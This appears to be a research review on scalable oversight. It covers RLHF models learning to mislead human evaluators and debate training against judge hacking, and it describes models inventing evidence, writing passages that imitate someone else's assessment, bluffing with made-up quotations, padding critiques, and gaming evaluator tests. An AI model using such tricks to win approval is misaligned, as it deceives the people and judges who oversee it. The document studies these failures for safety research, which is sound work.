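*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for judge hacking in two tasks. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a QuALITY text and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems.

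People are too slow to reward every answer during training, so the researchers used stand-ins for human approval. They trained the question-answering model twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of arguments about QuALITY texts, and the other on the general preferences of chatbot users. For programming tasks, they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on two or three simple tests of their own.

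Human evaluators then judged answers to 250 questions in each task, from the models before and after training, without knowing which version had written them. Thirty-five people judged the answers about a text, and they had three minutes per question and could look at the text. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, and they had ten minutes per program and could run it.

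| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the share of answers people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judgements that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers people accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' answers were hardly more correct after training than before. In the first column, evaluators judging the trained model made more mistakes than they would have by tossing a coin. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the question-answering model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they hadn't become careless.

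Before training, arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent and cited invented evidence that looked plausible. The programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests. One trained model's program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program failed the evaluator's first test, though it passed 58.3% of the full set. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for true answers instead, the models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong.

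The student evaluators also reported how confident they were, but those figures mean little because the payments rewarded overstating confidence. A student who claimed to be certain about a program earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while one who reported 75% confidence earned $4 if right and $2 if wrong. A student who was only 60% sure could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and $3.20 for reporting 75%. The researchers deliberately didn't use a proper scoring rule, because they wanted to discourage students from answering that they were unsure.

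In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that bugs in the training explain much of the result. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to fewer than 500 before the model saw them. The reward models didn't see the text at all. The model usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward models couldn't have recognised it, so the training could reward little except persuasiveness. When Chandna and colleagues retrained a model with the original code, it chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

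They then gave the full text to both the model and the general reward model, and also used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy now rose along with the reward. They did this for only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with people. Wen replied that human evaluators in a hurry can't check a long text either.

The results for questions are therefore good evidence about a judge whose approval is almost unrelated to the truth, but weaker evidence about training in which the model can find the answer and the judge can partly check it. The programming results have fewer known problems, although the code cut off about 30% of the task descriptions.

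### Google DeepMind's experiment with a critic

A single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, more than people can read during training. An AI model can act as the judge instead, and training on its judgments is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). The researchers who ran the largest experiment on debate training expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, so the judge will often be weaker than the expert.

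Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic can keep such a judge from rewarding errors. Their expert was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that they never updated. The tasks were mathematics problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students. Training with a critic went as follows:

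1. The proposer reasons in private and then writes a solution for the others to read.
2. The critic also reasons in private and then writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic receives the rest. If six votes favour the proposer, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

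The same model plays both roles, and training in each role changes it. In the comparison runs without a critic, the judge voted on the solution alone.

The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out validation problems. The expert started slightly below that level and soon passed it. Kenton and colleagues knew all the correct answers but used them only to measure progress, except in one further run where they rewarded the model for correct answers.

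| What determined the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on the solution alone | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after a critique | 74.7% |
| The true answer | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, the critic recovered

(74.74 − 72.63) ÷ (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 ÷ 4.67 ≈ 45%

of the gap between training on an unaided judge's verdicts and training on the truth. This is a share of the remaining gap, not of the whole improvement. Training without a critic had already raised accuracy by about six points, and the critic added about two.

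The 45% is also uncertain. It comes from three runs without a critic, four with one, and a single run on true answers. If the run on true answers had peaked one point higher, the share would have been 37%. The researchers calculate a 99.9% probability that training with a critic peaks higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

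Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued, even though the reward kept rising, whereas training with a critic kept accuracy near its peak. In practice, this stability matters more than the two extra points, because someone who trains a model on questions without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks and stop there.

### How the judge's reliability changed

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability by the Matthews correlation coefficient. Suppose the judge accepts *A* correct solutions and rejects *B*, and accepts *C* wrong solutions and rejects *D*. The coefficient is

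(*AD* − *BC*) ÷ √((*A* + *C*)(*A* + *B*)(*C* + *D*)(*B* + *D*)).

The correlation coefficient between the judge's verdicts and the correctness of the solutions is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of these and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient is 0.63, and the proposer's average reward is 75%. If the proposer then learns to get 25 of the 30 wrong solutions accepted, its average reward rises to 90% and the coefficient falls to 0.15, although it solves no more problems.

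This is roughly what happened without a critic. The coefficient fell steadily, even though the judge never changed. The proposer had learned to write authoritatively, to declare problems faulty, and to include passages written to look like someone else's assessment of the solution. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and increasingly repeated the proposer's steps.

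With a critic, the coefficient stayed stable for much longer. The judge went through the solution and the critique step by step. The proposer did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem faulty. The researchers don't know exactly why the critic had this effect.

Judge hacking may also be easier to learn than mathematics. In a separate test, the team trained models on a fifth of the problems. The model trained on true answers did much better on those problems than on new ones. For the models trained on the judge's verdicts, the difference in reward was smaller. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge makes similar mistakes on all kinds of problems, so a trick that works on a few works on many, while each problem may need different mathematics.

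Irving and colleagues had worried that training might cycle between honesty and lying. To check for this, the DeepMind team matched proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. The proposer improved for about the first 40% of training and the critic for about the first 25%. After that, neither clearly got better, and there was no clear sign of cycles.

### Why the critic needed a word limit

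The critic also exploited the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer, it won almost every debate, and accuracy fell sharply. The judge apparently mistook length for substance. The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes, so it can adapt to it, while the proposer has to prepare for any critique.

A critic that always wins is useless for training because the proposer gets almost no reward whether its answer is right or wrong. Suppose the judge at first accepts 90% of correct solutions and 30% of wrong ones, so a correct solution gets 0.60 more reward on average. If the critic becomes so persuasive that the judge accepts only 5% of correct solutions and 3% of wrong ones, the difference falls to 0.02. With eight votes per solution, chance alone moves the reward by about 0.07, so the proposer learns very little from that difference.

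The team therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and deducted points in proportion to any excess. All three limits worked about equally well. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A drawback of the 150-word limit is that a subtle error in a long proof may take more words to explain, and a critic that can't explain it may lose to a wrong solution. Barnes and colleagues had a similar problem when they gave human physicists 250 characters. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking by default unless the rules restrict the players.

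The critic's reward also gave it no reason to be fair. In most runs, its instructions told it to confirm correct solutions and never mislead the judge. It often conceded early in training but almost never did later, because conceding gave the judge's votes to the proposer. Critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way. Both kinds of critic pointed out steps the proposer had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems.

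Rewards also overrode instructions when the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers. The proposer started with much lower accuracy but reached about the same peak as one with normal instructions. Instructions are a mild test, though, so the result doesn't show that debate would correct a model that had learned dishonest aims in earlier training.

### Weaker judges and other remedies

In another set of runs, the team weakened the judge by taking away its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fewer than 50 words. This made the judge much easier to hack, and the critic often bluffed, for example by making up quotations from the solution. Letting the proposer reply had made no difference with the normal judge, but here it raised accuracy nearly to the level the normal judge had reached with a single critique.

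Several other ideas failed. Judge hacking came faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions than when it saw only one. Hörner and Onuchic had found that such comparisons can keep an informed expert honest, but only if the other expert knows nothing. Here, the same model wrote both solutions. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered the peak and made the later decline worse. Using critics that did not learn alongside the proposer worked no better than using no critic.

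To find out what was limiting the critic, the team also tried two ways of rewarding it for the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions correctly when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently tell correct solutions from incorrect ones but had trouble convincing the judge, whose verdicts may have been too erratic or too hard to change.

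The rules may have made this harder, because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so a judge who accepts the critic's objection may then have to solve the problem alone, which debate is supposed to make unnecessary.

### Why similar experiments disagree

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with another team's concurrent experiment, which trained Qwen3-30B to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. In that experiment, the proposals also improved during training, and with the weaker judge they improved more with a critic than without one. But the judge became less reliable. In one run, its verdicts agreed with the truth much less often after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the critic had learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language.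 When the critic had two turns, it would agree with the proposer in the first and attack the solution in the second, when the proposer could no longer reply.

The proposals could improve while the judge got worse because, as in the physicist's case, the expert's incentive depends on the difference between the approval rates for correct and wrong solutions. Suppose the judge now accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Most correct solutions lose, but being correct still raises the proposer's chance of winning by 18 percentage points. Training can therefore still work with a judge who is consistently too harsh, but not with one who rejects everything.

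In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated the pressure of training by generating many answers and selecting among them, which takes fewer resources than training a model. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge scored the results. The researchers then calculated how often the selected solution would be correct if the proposer submitted the highest-scoring of, say, ten random solutions and the critic used the most damaging of ten random critiques.

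If *N* solutions are ranked from lowest to highest score, the one with rank *r* is the best of *n* random draws with probability

(*r*/*N*)^*n* − ((*r* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

The top solution out of 50 therefore wins 18% of the time with ten draws, compared with 2% with a single draw.

Without a critic, this selection made the proposer's answers less accurate on programming problems, even as the judge's scores rose. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the decline, but choosing the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no further difference. A reply from the proposer helped on programming and visual puzzles but hurt on formal mathematical proofs. On the proofs, extra time to think helped the proposer more than any debate did.

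The average combines problems with different results. Stronger critiques did help on half of the ten programming problems, because the critic could find an input on which the program failed. On one problem where stronger critiques made things worse, even the best critiques included no such input.

| | Kenton and colleagues | The Qwen experiment | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Training | Training | Selection among samples |
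| Tasks | Mathematics that the model had not yet mastered | Mathematics that it had nearly mastered | Programming, puzzles and formal proofs |
| Length of each critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to several hundred words | One to three paragraphs |
| Proposals | Improved and stayed accurate | Improved | Improved once there was a critic |
| What training or selecting the critic did | Kept the judge reliable for longer | Led the judge to reject correct solutions | Almost nothing |

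**Difficulty.** Kenton and colleagues point out that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of its problems, so its developers had to shorten its reasoning to leave room for improvement. Easy problems also give the critic fewer honest ways to win. If 90% of solutions are correct, a critic that objects only to wrong ones can win at most 10% of debates, and it could win many more by learning to condemn correct ones. If 66% are correct, the limit for an honest critic rises to 34%.

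The critic's language quickly swayed one judge in the Qwen experiment, a model with 8 billion parameters, and swayed a stronger judge more slowly. Elasky and colleagues also found that, without any training, debate did better than consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

The strict word limit is probably an important reason DeepMind's judge held up, since the critic took over there too when it had no limit. The Qwen critic had more space for its attacks and sometimes had the last word after seeming to agree.

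Arcadia's and DeepMind's results also conflict on whether an untrained critic helps. Such a critic provided nearly all the benefit in Arcadia's study, but in DeepMind's preliminary runs untrained critics were no better than none. Arcadia only selected among answers the model would already write, whereas training can make a rare trick common and gives the proposer time to learn what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia calls its result inconclusive, because its questions may have been too easy or its selection too weak for a stronger critic to matter. Using several critiques of the same solution did help, but mostly because averaging the judge's scores made them less noisy.

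These experiments are recent, and some are small. The Qwen results come from a single random starting point. All the experiments used tasks with checkable answers, where a wrong solution usually contains a definite mistake. Still, they are more informative than Guan and Hou's attempt to train a prover and an estimator, in which the models hardly learned anything.

### Keeping only the first answer

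Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper, explains why a dishonest critic may not matter. After training, developers keep only the proposer's first answer, so users never see a critique and its honesty doesn't directly affect them. The post compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. The critic's argument will usually be stronger if the solution has a flaw, so a proposer that has to withstand these arguments learns to write solutions with fewer flaws.

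By this standard, the Qwen experiment partly succeeded, since the proposals got better even as the verdicts got worse. Most earlier debate studies instead measured how often the judge was right. A payer who wants a verdict on today's question still needs an honest critic or a judge who can recognize a dishonest one.

There are several reasons not to rely on this argument. Brown-Cohen and Kenton themselves found the critic's behaviour discouraging, because many of its critiques relied on capital letters and claims of catastrophic error instead of mathematics. Such a critic makes a word limit necessary, and the limit may exclude the objection that would have exposed a subtle mistake. Accuracy held up despite these critiques, but the researchers could see this only because the mathematics problems had known answers. On questions without known answers, nobody would notice if the critic's tricks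 had removed the proposer's incentive to be right.

The proposer and the critic are also the same model. Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that a model rewarded for exploiting flaws in its training may come to treat any means as acceptable, and they use debate mainly to prevent this. The same worry applies to a model rewarded for bluffing as a critic in half of its training. Separate models would avoid the problem but take twice as much memory. The experiment measured whether the proposer's answers were correct, but not whether the model had become more willing to deceive in other situations.

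There are also theoretical reasons for caution. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies two debaters who don't know in advance how the judge decides and must learn this from its verdicts. It constructs cases where two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, while two who cooperate learn them after a limited number of mistakes. A cooperative critic raises objections in good faith, which makes the verdict informative, but a critic who only wants to win may prevent the debater proposing answers from finding out what a correct one looks like.

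Wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm. For any number *d* above 1, Lechner and colleagues find problems that a learner can master with *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner on these problems makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, each wrong label eventually adds only about one mistake. So if *d* is 10 and 1% of verdicts are wrong, the debaters' error rate may stay several times higher than 1%, however long they train. These are worst cases, and real problems may be easier. Still, a critic that learns to produce wrong verdicts is more dangerous than one that only wastes the judge's time.

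Finally, debate gives accurate rewards only if both players try to win. Two copies of a model that already had other aims could cooperate to fool the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton start with models that don't yet do this and hope that training them against each other keeps them from learning to.

### Honest models and models that predict the evaluator

Even with a perfect judge and a perfectly honest critic, a model might not report what it believes. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train a model to do so when its evaluator can't observe the facts in question. They call an answer honest if it is the one the model considers most probable. They worry that training could instead produce an *evaluation simulator*, a model that gives whichever answer the evaluator would believe.

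Suppose an engineer labels 1,000 programs as correct or faulty, making 20 predictable mistakes, and developers reward a model for matching the labels. An honest model that labels every program correctly matches 980 of the engineer's labels, while an evaluation simulator, which predicts what the engineer will say, matches all 1,000. Friedl and colleagues prove that when a model can learn to predict the evaluator's mistakes, every model that earns the maximum reward in every situation is an evaluation simulator.

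Careful developers might therefore include only programs that the engineer is sure to label correctly. Both models then match all 1,000 labels and earn the same reward. They differ only later, when a program has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest model reports the fault, but the evaluation simulator reports that the program is correct. By the second theorem, if the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other situation, a training method that judges models only by their answers may produce the evaluation simulator. The proof relies on both goals leading to identical behaviour, and therefore equal rewards, throughout training.

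The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The model adapts perfectly to every change in its circumstances, which no real model does.
- The model and its developers describe the world in the same terms, so that every question has a clear meaning for both.
- The training method has no preference between models that perform equally well. In practice, training may favour whichever model is simpler, and that could be the honest one.
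- The evaluator would make a mistake somewhere. This is the easiest assumption to accept.

The result also rules out only certainty. It doesn't give the probability that training produces an evaluation simulator, which could be high or low.

It therefore does not contradict the experiments. Kenton and colleagues measured how many problems a model solved after limited training with a judge who made mistakes throughout, and they never claimed a guarantee. In their runs without a critic, the proposer gave up accuracy for approval, which is consistent with the first theorem. The critic slowed this, presumably by making the judge's mistakes rarer or harder to predict.

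The experiments can't settle the question from the second theorem either. The validation problems came from the same collection as the training problems, and the researchers knew all the answers. A model that was accurate on those problems but told its evaluators what they wanted to hear elsewhere would have received the same score as an honest one. Training by peer prediction has the same problem, because it also rewards a model only for its answers.

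Two models that give the same answers may still arrive at them differently, so Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on a model's internal activity as one direction for research. In an early attempt to detect misleading answers from internal activity, Wen and colleagues tested a detector that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed programs. The detector did little better than guessing on their own model, which had learned to mislead people simply from being trained to win their approval.
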